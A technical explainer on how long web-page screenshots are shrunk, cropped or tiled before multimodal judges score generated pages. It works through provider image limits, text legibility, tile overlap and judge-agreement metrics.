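# Downsampling, cropping and tiling of long web-page screenshots for multimodal judges

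## How a web page becomes an image that a model can judge

A multimodal judge is a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text as input) used to score or compare web pages. Research groups use these judges in benchmarks to rank models that write web pages, and in reinforcement learning to provide the reward for training such models. The judge works mainly from screenshots, but a screenshot of a whole page is often many screens tall, and models limit the number of pixels per image. The evaluator or the model's own software therefore has to shrink a long screenshot, crop it or split it into several images before the judge can score it. Each method loses different information, which may change the score.

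### Why evaluators judge the picture

A judge needs to see the rendered page because correct-looking code can produce a broken one, although reading only the source code would be cheaper. In *PrismaCoder* (2026), which uses one checklist for the code and another for the rendered image, a generated page passed every code check, for a weighted score of 1.0, but its footer overlapped the Services section on screen. Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* that nobody can reliably assess rich visual output until the code has run and the browser has drawn the page.

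Some judges, such as the static judge in *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), receive the page's source code along with screenshots. The screenshot judge in *BoT-GRPO* (2026) receives only the image and the user's request, so its signal stays independent of a separate code judge. A screenshot records only one state of the page, and resizing or cutting the image cannot recover what that state leaves out. The Qwen Team point out that screenshots miss dropdown menus, dialogs and elements that appear only on scrolling.

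### Two judging tasks

Fidelity judging scores how closely a generated page matches a reference page. *WebCoder* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system for training an agent to write web pages, gives its fidelity judge images of the reference page and the rendered attempt. The judge grades overall appearance, coverage of the reference's sections, layout, matching text, and "rendering health", meaning the absence of blank areas, overlaps and broken images.

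In reference-free judging, the judge has no target image and scores the page against a written request or general design criteria. Dou and colleagues use a second judge for this, which receives one screenshot and the task text and grades design, content, visible signs of working functions and rendering health. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *WebGen-V Bench* that a reference would be unsuitable here because the same instruction allows many valid designs.

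Reducing the image affects the two tasks differently. With a reference, the judge can notice a missing section by comparing the images, provided the reference image still includes that section. Without one, the judge can learn only from the request that the page should have had, for example, a testimonials block. However, fidelity judging depends partly on small differences in font weight or corner radius. Shrinking blurs these in both images and may make a mediocre copy look closer to the original than it is.

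### From the browser to the score

A hypothetical page has a menu at the top, a pricing table halfway down and a footer at the bottom. The evaluator opens it in an automated browser with a fixed viewport, here 1920×1080 pixels. The viewport is the part of a page visible in the window at one time, and it is fixed because many pages rearrange themselves when the window changes width. The *Emulation* page in the documentation for Playwright, a widely used browser-automation library, shows how to set the viewport and, separately, a device scale factor that imitates a high-density screen.

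Because of that second setting, anyone who looks only at an image's dimensions can misjudge the size of the page. One reference image in *WebCoder* measures 3840×13,606 pixels, but the task calls for a page 1440 pixels wide and about 5,102 tall, so the image has roughly 2.7 pixels per layout pixel in each direction. Shrinking it to 1440 pixels wide would only return the text to its ordinary screen size.

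The next step is the full-page capture, a single image of the whole scrollable page. Playwright's *Screenshots* describes the result "as if you had a very tall screen". The invented page is ten viewports long, so its capture measures 1920×10,800 pixels.

Ten viewports is a realistic length for a long page. *LongWebBench* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long-page generation, contains 490 real pages measured at a viewport of 1920×1080. Most span 3 to 10 viewports, about 31% exceed 10, and some reach 30, or 32,400 pixels of height. The benchmark includes only pages taller than three viewports, so these figures do not describe the web at large. Travel, community and government pages in the collection tend to be short, while reference and documentation pages often exceed 16 viewports.

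The screenshot must then fit the model's limits. Providers set an edge limit (the longest side in pixels that a model accepts), a token budget (the largest number of patches or visual tokens allowed for one image), or both. Anthropic sets both for each of its models and shrinks any image that exceeds either one. It also advises developers to resize images themselves before uploading, so that they have the exact image the model processes. OpenAI's "detail" setting controls resizing. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6000×6000 image comes to 35,344 patches at the "original" setting, which is over the limit, and to 2,500 after resizing at the "high" setting. OpenAI rejects an image that is still too large after processing, which an evaluator is unlikely to miss. But when an image is resized automatically, the judge returns a score as usual, and the evaluator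 may never notice that the judge worked from a much smaller image.

The model then divides the image into patches, small squares of pixels that it processes as single units. Anthropic uses squares of 28×28 pixels and counts each as one visual token, the unit in which a model takes in and bills image content. An image costs

⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

visual tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. Other models use other squares and other prices. In a worked example from OpenAI, a 1024×1024 image becomes 32×32 = 1,024 patches, each 32 pixels wide, and a multiplier of 1.2 turns those into 1,229 billed tokens.

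The final step is scoring. In *WebCoder*, the judge picks one of five levels for each criterion, from "excellent" to "broken", and the training software converts these to numbers between 1 and 0 and takes a weighted sum. It uses the median of three gradings because repeated gradings of one screenshot varied with a standard deviation of 0.074 on that scale; taking the median cut this to 0.019. Repeated grading reduces random variation but cannot restore detail that all three gradings lacked. The prompts also tell the judge to score strictly from the supplied screenshots and not to speculate about anything outside them, so the judgement also leaves out anything removed when the screenshots were prepared.

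### Downsampling, cropping and tiling

Downsampling shrinks an image to fewer pixels while keeping its proportions, which removes fine detail. The scale factor is the new width divided by the old one. At a scale factor of 0.25, the ten-viewport capture becomes 480×2,700 pixels, and 16-pixel text becomes 4 pixels high.

Cropping keeps one part of the capture and discards the rest. Evaluators often keep the first viewport, which in this example leaves the menu sharp but drops the lower nine tenths of the page, including the pricing table and the footer.

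Tiling means cutting the capture into several images and sending them all. Zhao and colleagues cut at viewport height and supply the tiles in order from top to bottom. No single image then shows how parts in different tiles relate, such as whether the footer's margins match the header's, and a cut may run through the middle of the pricing table. Section cuts avoid such splits by following the page's own blocks. Wang and colleagues use the page's code to make these cuts. They take containers such as headers, footers and sections that are more than 50 pixels tall, merge those that overlap, and save a separate image of each.

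The following figures for the invented page use 28×28 patches and assume that no limit forces any further shrinking.

| Treatment | Images sent | Visual tokens | Height of 16-pixel text | Share of page included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched capture | 1 | 26,634 | 16 pixels | 100% |
| Downsampled to 0.25 | 1 | 1,746 | 4 pixels | 100% |
| Cropped to first viewport | 1 | 2,691 | 16 pixels | 10% |
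| Cut into ten viewport tiles | 10 | 26,910 | 16 pixels | 100% |

Tiling does not reduce the total number of tokens, but it makes each image smaller. This matters because OpenAI applies its patch limit to each image separately, although all the images together must still fit in the model's context. Downsampling uses fewer tokens because each patch covers more of the page. At a scale factor of 0.25, one 28-pixel patch spans 112×112 pixels of the original capture, enough to hold a small button, its label and the gap beside it.

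From here on, "tile" means an image that the evaluator has cut from the capture. Some models, or the software in front of them, also divide an image into tiles internally. According to a post on OpenAI's developer forum about older models, *GPT-4 Vision Pixel Limitations*, the service shrank an image until its shorter side was at most 768 pixels and then read a square image in four tiles. Another post there, *[Responses API] GPT 5 Nano ignores the detail parameter on image inputs*, gives the base tile as 512×512 pixels and adds that GPT-5 mini and nano work with patches instead. Both kinds of internal division happen after the shrinking, so they recover no detail. An evaluator who cuts the capture beforehand sends the pieces as separate images, each with its own pixel allowance.

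### Measuring whether a judge is right

One way to test a judge is to plant defects in a page and count how many it finds. Wang and colleagues altered font sizes, spacing and image proportions in chosen sections, recorded every change, and had the judge label each section as degraded or clean for text, layout and media. Precision is the share of the judge's "degraded" labels that are correct. Recall is the share of the planted defects that it finds. If an evaluator plants 20 defects and the judge reports 15, of which 12 are real, precision is 12/15 = 0.80 and recall is 12/20 = 0.60. F1 combines the two as

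F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 0.69 here and stays low whenever either part is low. With several kinds of defect, a micro average pools all the decisions before calculating, while a macro average calculates each kind separately and takes the mean.

When there is no planted answer, researchers compare the judge's scores with people's. Pearson's r measures how nearly the two sets of scores fall on a straight line, and Spearman's ρ does the same for ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of item pairs that the judge and people order alike minus the share they order differently. All three run from −1 to 1 and can reach 1 even when the scores are not equal. In *Omni2Web* (2026), a benchmark of website development from audiovisual input, the automatic scores on one component correlated with human scores at r = 0.888 but were about 10 percentage points lower. On another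 component, the average difference was zero but the correlation was only 0.361. A high correlation is enough for ranking models, but applying a pass mark also requires scores at the right level.

Pairwise agreement is closer to what a user does when choosing between two pages. Sansford and colleagues took 200 pairs from WebDev Arena, a collection of human votes on generated pages, leaving out pairs that people had called ties. They counted an agreement when the judge scored the preferred page higher, a disagreement when it scored that page lower, and a draw when the scores were equal. A judge that scored image and code separately on four criteria reached 69.5% agreement, with 8.5% draws and 22.0% disagreement. A judge that gave a single overall score reached 48.5% agreement, with 28.5% draws and 23.0% disagreement. The two judges contradicted people about equally often, so draws account for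 nearly all of the 21-point gap in agreement. Excluding draws raises the agreement rates to 76% and 68% and narrows the gap to 8 points, so an agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how draws were counted.

A judge can also rank models much as people do while often disagreeing with them on individual comparisons. The Qwen Team compared judges with people on 671 web-development tasks across eight models, which form 28 pairs. The judge whose ranking was closest to people's reached τ = 0.786, equivalent to ordering 25 of the 28 pairs as people did, but it matched only 34% to 36% of individual human comparisons. Another judge's ranking agreed slightly less with people's, at τ = 0.714, but it matched 40% to 41% of the comparisons. Averaging over hundreds of tasks partly cancels errors on single pages, so page-level measures are better for testing whether a judge noticed a broken footer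 in a shrunken image.

How often model judges agree with human experts also depends on the judges' instructions. In *WebVR* (2026), where models recreate web pages from videos, judges agreed with interface-design experts 59.3% to 66.7% of the time without a detailed scoring rubric and 76.7% to 86.7% with one. So an experiment that changes both the image format and the prompt cannot show which one changed the score.

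## How much detail published input limits leave in a long page

Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba publish their resizing rules, so an evaluator can calculate how large a page's text will be when it reaches one of their models. For example, a full-page capture with 16-pixel body text might measure 1920×7560 pixels, the height of seven 1080-pixel viewports.

In common web fonts, a lower-case "x" is about half as tall as the font size, so in 16-pixel text it is about 8 pixels tall. An "e" has three horizontal strokes with two gaps between them, so drawing it cleanly takes at least five rows of pixels, or a font size of about 10. This is only a rough minimum, because grey shading around the letters carries some extra information and a model may identify a blurred word from the words around it.

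### Anthropic: an edge limit and a token budget

Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the resizing rule as code. An image keeps its size if each side, rounded up to a multiple of 28 pixels, is within the edge limit and the image's 28×28 patches fit the token budget. Otherwise, the code finds the largest size with the same proportions that meets both limits. Anthropic then adds empty pixels on the right and at the bottom to complete the last patches.

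Anthropic's *Vision* lists two tiers of input limits for Claude models. Claude 4.7 and later models are in the high-resolution tier, which has an edge limit of 2,576 pixels and a budget of 4,784 tokens. All other Claude models are in the standard tier, which has an edge limit of 1,568 pixels and a budget of 1,568 tokens.

On the standard tier, the example page shrinks to 398×1,568 pixels, a scale factor of 0.21. Its 16-pixel text becomes 3.3 pixels, with lower-case letters less than 2 pixels tall. The high-resolution tier leaves 654×2,576 pixels and 5.5-pixel text, well under the rough mark of 10, while a 48-pixel headline shrinks to about 16 pixels. The headings, colours and arrangement of blocks therefore remain visible to the judge, but body text is probably a blur, and an 8-pixel misalignment shrinks to less than 3 pixels.

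The page's shape causes much of this loss. At 654×2,576 pixels, the image uses 24×92 = 2,208 patches, leaving 54% of the token budget unused. If the token budget were the only limit, the page could stay at about 967×3,808 pixels, with 8-pixel text.

Anthropic notes that the token budget decides the final size of nearly all photos and screenshots, and that the edge limit takes over only for elongated images. Full-page captures are often that elongated. An image at the high-resolution edge limit is 92 patches tall and can be 52 patches wide before it uses up the budget, since 52×92 = 4,784. The edge limit therefore takes over once a page is about 1.77 times as tall as it is wide. For a page 1920 pixels wide, that happens at roughly 3,400 pixels, a little over three viewports. Beyond that height H, 16-pixel text comes out at

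16 × 2,576 / H

pixels, so doubling the length of the page halves the size of its text.

Anthropic rejects any image with a side longer than 8,000 pixels, which is 7.4 viewports of page height. The example page passes, but the ten-viewport page described earlier would fail, as would the roughly 31% of pages in *LongWebBench* that exceed ten viewports. If an evaluator shrank the ten-viewport capture to 8,000 pixels tall, Anthropic would accept it but shrink it again to 458×2,576 pixels, reducing its text to 3.8 pixels.

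At the time of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic recommended images of at most 1,568 pixels on each side, the same edge limit as the standard tier, and 1.15 megapixels in total. Those limits also reduce the example page to 398×1,568 pixels.

### OpenAI: from 512-pixel squares to patches

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 follow the older rule mentioned earlier. At the "high" setting, OpenAI first fits the image inside a 2,048-pixel square, then applies the 768-pixel limit to the shorter side. It bills for each 512-pixel square needed to cover the result.

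Fitting the example page inside the 2,048-pixel square reduces it to 520×2,048 pixels, with 4.3-pixel text. The 768-pixel limit then has no effect because the shorter side is already below it. The image needs two columns of four squares, although the second column covers only 8 pixels of its width. It counts as 1,445 tokens for GPT-4o (85 plus 170 per square) and 1,190 for GPT-5.

Newer models count patches of 32×32 pixels. OpenAI first applies an edge limit, then counts the patches and shrinks the image further if they exceed the budget for the chosen setting. The limits have changed from one model to the next:

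- GPT-5.5 at "high" allows 2,048 pixels on the longest side and 2,500 patches. The page again becomes 520×2,048 and uses only 1,088 patches.
- GPT-5.5 at "original" allows 6,000 pixels and 10,000 patches. The page becomes 1524×6,000, with text of 12.7 pixels, so "original" does not always mean the original size.
- GPT-5.6 at "high" has the same limits as GPT-5.5 at that setting.
- GPT-6 Astra at "high" keeps the budget of 2,500 patches but raises the edge limit to 65,535 pixels. The page becomes about 800×3,150, with text of 6.7 pixels.
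- GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra at "original" leave the page at full size, where it takes 60×237 = 14,220 patches.

The "low" setting on GPT-6 Astra shrinks the page to fit inside a 512-pixel square. The resulting image is 130×512 pixels, with text about 1 pixel high. OpenAI recommends this setting only for coarse understanding.

On these newer models, OpenAI rejects an image that still needs more than 30,000 patches after resizing. A page 1920 pixels wide reaches that limit at a height of 16,000 pixels, just under 15 viewports. Capturing the example page at a device scale factor of 2 produces a 3840×15,120-pixel image that needs 56,760 patches, so OpenAI rejects it at "original". At "high", GPT-6 Astra accepts the denser capture but reduces it to about 800×3,150 pixels, the same as before, because the final size there depends only on the page's proportions.

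### Alibaba and Google: limits on area and on tokens

Alibaba limits the total number of pixels. Alibaba Cloud's *Image and video understanding* gives one rule for its Qwen3.7, Qwen3.6, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-VL models, with approximate code. Each visual token covers 32×32 pixels, and the default cap is 2,621,440 pixels. If an image exceeds the cap, the code divides both sides by

β = √(width × height / cap)

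and rounds each one down to a multiple of 32. For the example page β is 2.35, and the result is 800×3,200 pixels. Text comes out at 6.8 pixels, close to GPT-6 Astra's "high" setting. Because the code rounds the two sides separately, it also stretches the page vertically by 1.6%.

The "vl_high_resolution_images" setting raises the cap to 16,777,216 pixels, which leaves the example page at 1920×7,552, essentially full size. Pages of this width keep their full size up to about 8,700 pixels tall, or eight viewports. Alibaba shrinks taller pages and rejects only images with one side more than 200 times as long as the other. Alibaba Cloud's *Text Generation and Visual Understanding* lists a 16-million-pixel maximum for several models with a one-million-token context.

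The company hosting an open-weight model may set the limit on image size. Cerebras, one such host, gives a maximum of 1,344×1,344 pixels for its current configuration of Kimi K3 in *image inputs* and warns that other configurations can differ. Fitting the example page inside that square would leave an image of about 341×1,344 pixels with 2.8-pixel text. Readers therefore can't tell how large the image was if an evaluator reports only the model's name.

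Google publishes token counts for Gemini but not pixel sizes, so text height cannot be calculated. According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 4 and Gemini 3 use about 1,120 tokens for an image by default and 2,240 at the "ultra_high" setting. If Google spreads the default allowance evenly over the example page, each token covers a square about 114 pixels wide. At "ultra_high" the square is 80 pixels wide, close to the 82 pixels one patch covers on Claude's high-resolution tier. For Gemini 2.5, Google listed the default as 256 tokens plus "Pan & Scan" (about 2,048).

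### One tall image or seven tiles

On Claude's high-resolution tier, a viewport tile of 1920×1080 pixels fits both limits, so seven tiles show the whole example page at full size. They use 18,837 tokens, about 8.5 times as many as the single shrunken image. At Anthropic's price of $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, the tiles cost about $75 per thousand pages, compared with $9 for the single image. Judging fidelity to a reference page of the same length doubles both costs.

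The table shows the result of applying each provider's rules to the example page, first as one image and then as seven viewport tiles. The token figures include OpenAI's billing multiplier. Prices per token differ between models, so the token counts can be compared only within a row.

| Model and setting | Size of one tall image | Text in one image | Tokens for one image | Text in seven tiles | Tokens for seven tiles |
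|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, standard tier | 398×1,568 | 3.3 px | 840 | 12.1 px | 10,920 |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 654×2,576 | 5.5 px | 2,208 | 16 px | 18,837 |
| GPT-4o, "high" | 520×2,048 | 4.3 px | 1,445 | 11.4 px | 7,735 |
| GPT-5.5, "high" | 520×2,048 | 4.3 px | 1,306 | 16 px | 17,136 |
| GPT-5.5, "original" | 1524×6,000 | 12.7 px | 10,829 | 16 px | 17,136 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 800×3,150 | 6.7 px | 2,970 | 16 px | 17,136 |
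| GPT-6 Astra, "original" | 1920×7,560 | 16 px | 17,064 | 16 px | 17,136 |
| Qwen3.7, default | 800×3,200 | 6.8 px | 2,502 | 16 px | 14,294 |
| Qwen3.7, high resolution | 1920×7,552 | 16 px | 14,162 | 16 px | 14,294 |
| Gemini 4, default | not published | unknown | about 1,120 | unknown | about 7,840 |

Tiling does not always preserve full size. Claude's standard tier shrinks each viewport tile to 1456×819 pixels, and GPT-4o's rule shrinks it to 1365×768. The standard tier shrinks any tile that spans the page's 1920-pixel width, because that width exceeds its edge limit. To keep text at full size on that tier, an evaluator has to split the page into columns as well, or capture it in a narrower viewport, which may change the layout.

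Seven tiles are also more than Claude's high-resolution tier requires. At a width of 1,920 pixels, a tile can be 1,932 pixels tall before the token budget forces it to shrink, so four tiles of 1,890 pixels cover the example page at full size. They use 18,768 tokens, almost the same as seven tiles, but need three cuts instead of six, which leaves fewer places where a table or card can be split. Overlapping the tiles would repair some splits but use more tokens.

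With GPT-6 Astra at the "original" setting, tiling the example page adds no detail, because the single image and the seven tiles contain the same pixels. They also cost nearly the same. For pages up to 16,000 pixels tall at this setting, the choice depends on whether the model judges better from one tall image or several short ones, not on resolution.

### Pages of different heights reach the judge at different sizes

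Most of these rules calculate the scale factor for each image separately. Suppose two models receive the same request, and one produces the complete example page while the other leaves out the lower half, so its page is 3,780 pixels tall. On Claude's high-resolution tier, the complete page arrives at 654×2,576 pixels with text 5.5 pixels high, and the half page arrives at 1308×2,576 with text 10.9 pixels high. By the rough mark of 10 pixels, the judge can read the body text only on the incomplete page.

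The size of the gap depends on the kind of limit. Halving a page's height doubles its scale factor under an edge limit, but multiplies it by about 1.4 (√2) under a limit on patches or total pixels. With GPT-6 Astra at "high", text would be 6.7 pixels in the complete page and about 9.3 in the half page. Qwen3.7's default would give 6.8 and 9.5. At "original", GPT-6 Astra keeps both pages at full size, so there is no gap.

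If a layout error adds 3,780 pixels of blank space to the bottom of a short page, Claude's resizing rule halves the size of everything above it. The judge then sees less detail, even in content that the error did not affect.

All this follows from arithmetic, not from measurements of scores, and it could bias scores in either direction. A judge might find the larger, sharper page better made, or it might notice typos and misalignments that stay hidden on the smaller one. In fidelity judging, if the attempt omits half of the reference page, a headline copied exactly from the reference appears twice as large in the attempt. Anthropic states that Claude receives no metadata from images, so a Claude judge has to infer the difference in scale from the pictures unless the evaluator gives the original dimensions in the prompt.

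An evaluator can remove the difference in scale by shrinking both captures by the factor that the taller one needs, but this discards detail that the shorter page could have kept. Cutting both pages into tiles of the same size also equalizes the scale, and it avoids that loss if the tiles fit the model's limits.

### Resizing without a warning

Developers can make Anthropic's API return an error instead of automatically resizing an oversized image by adding a "transformations" field to the image and setting "oversized_image" to "error". The error message gives the image's dimensions and the largest size that would fit. Anthropic's token-counting service applies the same check to images embedded in the request, so an evaluator can test captures before paying for any judgements. It cannot check images supplied as web addresses or file IDs.

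The error setting is useful when an evaluator changes judges. A 1920×1080 tile fits within the limit of a model on the high-resolution tier, but a standard-tier model would shrink it to 1456×819. The error setting stops the run instead of letting the benchmark continue with smaller text.

A similar change can happen with OpenAI's models through the default setting, "auto". For GPT-5.4, "auto" means "high", which gives the example page 4.3-pixel text. For GPT-5.5, it means "original", which gives 12.7-pixel text. Switching the judge from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 without changing any other code therefore roughly triples the text size. If the new judge agrees better with people, the larger image may account for part of the improvement.

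The image token count in the response is another way to check whether the page was shrunk. Cerebras calls this count authoritative, and Alibaba's responses also include one. If a Qwen3.7 response lists about 2,500 image tokens for the example page, the page was shrunk to fit the default cap, since it would have used about 14,000 at full size.

File-size limits can also reduce detail. Anthropic accepts at most 10 MB per image on its own service and 5 MB through Amazon Bedrock, measured after encoding the file as text. Alibaba also sets a 10 MB limit for encoded images. A full-page capture with many photographs may exceed these limits, so the evaluator may save it as a compressed JPEG. Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text difficult to read. Compression doesn't change the pixel dimensions, so checking them would not reveal this damage.

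Limits on the number of images are less likely to matter. Anthropic allows 100 images per request for models with a 200,000-token context and 600 for its other models. OpenAI allows 1,500, up to 512 MB in total. Alibaba accepts up to 2,048 for Qwen3.7-Plus if the evaluator supplies web addresses or file paths, but only 250 as encoded text. At 2,691 tokens per tile, 600 viewport tiles would take about 1.6 million tokens, so an evaluator will probably reach the context limit or run out of budget first.

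Anthropic applies a stricter size limit to every image in a request that contains more than 20 images, and advises keeping both sides of each image within 3,000 pixels. Comparing two pages of eleven viewports each takes 22 tiles. The tiles are small enough, but adding a full-page overview could get the request rejected, even though Anthropic would accept and shrink the overview if it were sent alone.

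### Whether the model uses the pixels

These calculations show how much detail the provider passes to the model, not how well the model reads it. A judge might miss a broken footer at full size, or recognize one from a blurred outline in a shrunken image. Only tests with known defects and known text can measure how well a judge reads the page.

Alibaba's advice suggests that the benefit of extra pixels depends on the task. It warns that its default compression may lose detail and reduce accuracy, and recommends the high-resolution setting for fine text and small objects. In the same guide, it advises developers to scale images down before uploading because high-resolution images do not improve "detection accuracy" and make failed calls more likely. A web-page judge has to both read small print and locate objects, and the two recommendations are compatible if reading small print needs more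 pixels than locating an object does.

Google reports that quality on PDF documents usually stops improving at 560 tokens per page. This is weak evidence about long web pages, since a standard document page is far smaller than seven viewports. Google recommends 1,120 tokens for most image analysis and 2,240 for specific uses, such as operating a computer, or where testing shows a clear gain.

OpenAI advises enlarging small text and, where available, using "original" detail. It also says its models struggle with panoramic images. If they also struggle with very tall images, a page sent whole to GPT-6 Astra could be harder to judge than the same pixels cut into tiles.

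## What cropping and cutting hide, and how tile scores are combined

Cropping and tiling can avoid the blur that shrinking causes, but a judge cannot see anything outside a crop. Tiling splits elements that cross a cut, and the evaluator has to turn several partial views into one score.

### What a crop leaves out

The first viewport of the 7,560-pixel example page covers 14% of its height. It would cover about 3% of the longest pages that Zhao and colleagues collected, which are 30 viewports long. If a defect is equally likely to be at any height on the example page, a first-viewport crop has a 14% chance of containing it. With three such defects, placed independently, the chance that the crop contains at least one is 1 − (6/7)³, or 37%. These figures are calculations, and real defects may cluster in some parts of a page.

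A crop also hides whether the rest of the page exists. If one model stops after the opening banner and another completes the page below an identical banner, their crops are the same and the judge has no basis for scoring them differently. If the request calls for a pricing table and the crop doesn't show one, the judge can't tell whether the table is missing or further down the page. In fidelity judging, when both captures are cropped, the judge compares only the banners.

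A cap on the capture's height is a milder form of cropping. Memory is one reason for such caps. SavePage, a screenshot service, estimates that a page 1440 pixels wide and 15,000 tall takes about 82 MB uncompressed, and four times that at double pixel density. SavePage's response includes the captured height, so the caller can tell whether the tool stopped early. By calculation, a cap of 8,000 pixels would keep the whole example page, 74% of a ten-viewport page and 25% of a 30-viewport page. The missing part is always the end of the page, where footers and contact forms usually are, so a judge that doesn't know about the cap may conclude that the page has no footer.

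When a screenshot shows only the first viewport of a scrolling page, the prompt has to explain that the page continues, because a paragraph cut off at the bottom is normal there. It would be a defect in the infographics, slides and dashboards that Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to write in *AesCode*. Those must fit on a single canvas, and one of their automatic checks measures whether the content stays inside it.

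### Where fixed cuts fall

In *Understanding very large images*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a blind developer wanted a model to describe a web page whose screenshot measured about 1200×20,000 pixels. He worried that a cut through a line of text would make it unreadable in both tiles, and that a table split across several tiles would look like several unrelated tables.

The risk depends on the height of the element. If cuts fall at random relative to the content, tiles of height H split an element of height h with probability

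h / H

as long as the element is no taller than the tile. With 1,080-pixel tiles, a 24-pixel line of text has a 2% chance of being split, a 400-pixel card 37% and an 800-pixel pricing table 74%. Cards in a row share the same top and bottom edges, so a single cut usually splits all of them. Real cuts are not quite random, though. Designers often make the opening banner exactly one viewport tall, in which case the first cut falls neatly below it.

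The same problem occurs when models divide images internally. *Mini-Monkey* (2024) calls it the "semantic sawtooth effect". Crops that don't overlap cut through objects and text, which makes small or irregular shapes harder to recognize. *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) moved digits gradually across patch boundaries. Horizontal cuts, which viewport tiles also use, hurt reading more than vertical ones because a horizontal cut divides every character in the line, while a vertical cut divides at most one.

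In the same test, however, one model, LLaVA-1.5, read the digits best when a boundary ran through them. But both halves were still in one image, and the models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how a judge would do when it receives the top half of a line in one image and the bottom half in the next.

Smaller tiles split more elements, but they can still help a model find detail. *MRD* (2025) tested crops of several sizes on a benchmark of high-resolution images, and 112-pixel crops gave the best results overall. In several cases, though, they did worse than other sizes because they broke up objects.

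A web-page judge may also mistake a cut for a design fault. A cut can leave a card without a lower border or a button without its bottom half, which the judge should report if the page itself is broken. *OpenSkillEval* (2026) asks its judge to check that no elements are "overlapping or clipped", and explains that boundary cuts between the detail images are screenshot artifacts. The explanation should prevent some false alarms, but it may also lead the judge to excuse a card that really is clipped near a tile's edge.

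### Overlapping tiles

If neighbouring tiles share a strip at least as tall as an element, at least one tile shows that element whole. For a page of height L, tiles of height H and an overlap of o, the number of tiles is

⌈(L − o) / (H − o)⌉

Keeping every 400-pixel card on the example page whole in at least one tile therefore takes 11 viewport tiles instead of 7. On Claude's high-resolution tier, that raises the image tokens from 18,837 to 29,601.

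A smaller overlap lowers the risk without removing it. When o is less than h, the chance that no tile shows the whole element is

(h − o) / (H − o)

*AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of judgement and skill in interface design, uses tiles 1,800 pixels tall that overlap by 180 pixels. By this formula, a 400-pixel card has a 14% chance of not appearing whole in any tile, compared with 22% if the tiles did not overlap. Buttons and lines of text fit within the overlap, so each appears whole in at least one tile.

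Deng and colleagues start a new tile every 1,620 pixels. If the last tile doesn't end exactly at the bottom of the page, they add one that does. A page 7,560 pixels tall gets five tiles, and the last two share 900 pixels. This avoids a thin leftover tile but shows the judge much of the page's ending twice.

Duplicated content can lead a judge to think the page repeats a section, or to count one defect twice. *Secret MCP* (Jo, 2026) describes a system that writes design specifications from screenshots and handles duplication by recording where each tile sits on the page. It uses 1,600-pixel tiles with an 80-pixel overlap, and instructs the model to treat the overlap as duplicate evidence and merge it by position. Jo tested whether the system kept its records and documents in order, but not whether the model merged duplicates correctly, and the task involved no scoring.

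A model that crops images internally can remove the duplicates created by overlap. *MolmoAct* (2025), a model for controlling robots, overlaps its crops by about 56 pixels so that patches at the border have neighbours on both sides. It then discards the overlapping features before they reach the language model, and the overlap improves performance. An evaluator who sends tiles to a commercial model can't discard these features, so they have to explain the overlap in the prompt.

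### Cuts that follow the page's structure

Wang and colleagues cut the page along its own containers. They leave out containers no more than 50 pixels tall and merge any whose bounding boxes (the smallest rectangles that enclose them) overlap. They pair each resulting image with the text and pictures from that part of the page.

As a side effect, merging lets the judge see when sections overlap. If a faulty footer slides up over the Services section, the two boxes intersect and the judge receives both in one image. However, the published algorithm sets no maximum height, so a decorative panel that touches several sections could join them into one very tall image.

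The method can also remove evidence. It drops a thin notice bar unless the bar belongs to a taller container. Each section's bounding box excludes the margins around the section, so two pages with the same sections, one with 20-pixel gaps between them and the other with 200-pixel gaps, could produce identical section images. A judge asked whether the spacing is even could then assess only the spacing inside each section.

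Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *WebUIBench*, instead start from a fixed slice height and adjust each cut:

1. Place a provisional cut one slice height below the previous one.
2. Find all the elements that cross it.
3. Move the cut down to the lowest bottom edge among those elements.
4. If the part of the page left below is no taller than a set minimum, add it to the current slice.

Suppose the slice height is 1,080 pixels and a card runs from 900 to 1,300. The cut moves to 1,300 and the card stays whole. But the published procedure checks for crossings only once. An element in the next column that runs from 1,200 to 1,500 doesn't cross the provisional cut at 1,080, but the new cut splits it. Checking again after each move would prevent this, although the slice might keep growing on a page with staggered columns.

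Lin and colleagues cut 719 pages into 2,488 slices, about 3.5 per page, and used them for questions about reading and coding web pages. Before slicing, they shortened overly long pages by deleting repeated elements. That is reasonable for writing test questions, but an evaluator who did it to a generated page would delete part of what the judge should score.

Slices of different heights can also reach the judge at different scales. A section 1,920 pixels wide and 3,000 tall exceeds the token budget on Claude's high-resolution tier and shrinks until its 16-pixel text is about 13 pixels high. A shorter section on the same page keeps its full size. The difference is much smaller than for a whole page, but it can still make headings of the same size look different in size.

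*Vision2Web* (2026) leaves the image whole and instructs its judge to separate the page into functional blocks and score each one independently against the prototype. This creates no seams, but it doesn't prevent the loss of detail from downsampling. The second-highest score allows a misalignment of less than 2 pixels. If an evaluator sent the example page whole to Claude's high-resolution tier, a 2-pixel misalignment would shrink to about 0.7 pixels.

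### An overview alongside the tiles

A shrunken image of the whole page shows the judge how the tiles fit together. For pages taller than 1,800 pixels, Deng and colleagues send an overview 1,500 pixels tall, followed by the full-size tiles from top to bottom, each labelled with its position. *OpenSkillEval* also sends a full-page overview first and detail crops after it.

Shrinking a 7,560-pixel-tall page to a 1,500-pixel overview reduces 16-pixel text to about 3 pixels, so the judge has to use the tiles to read text and check fine alignment. The overview can show that a section is missing, that one column is far longer than its neighbour or that half the page is blank.

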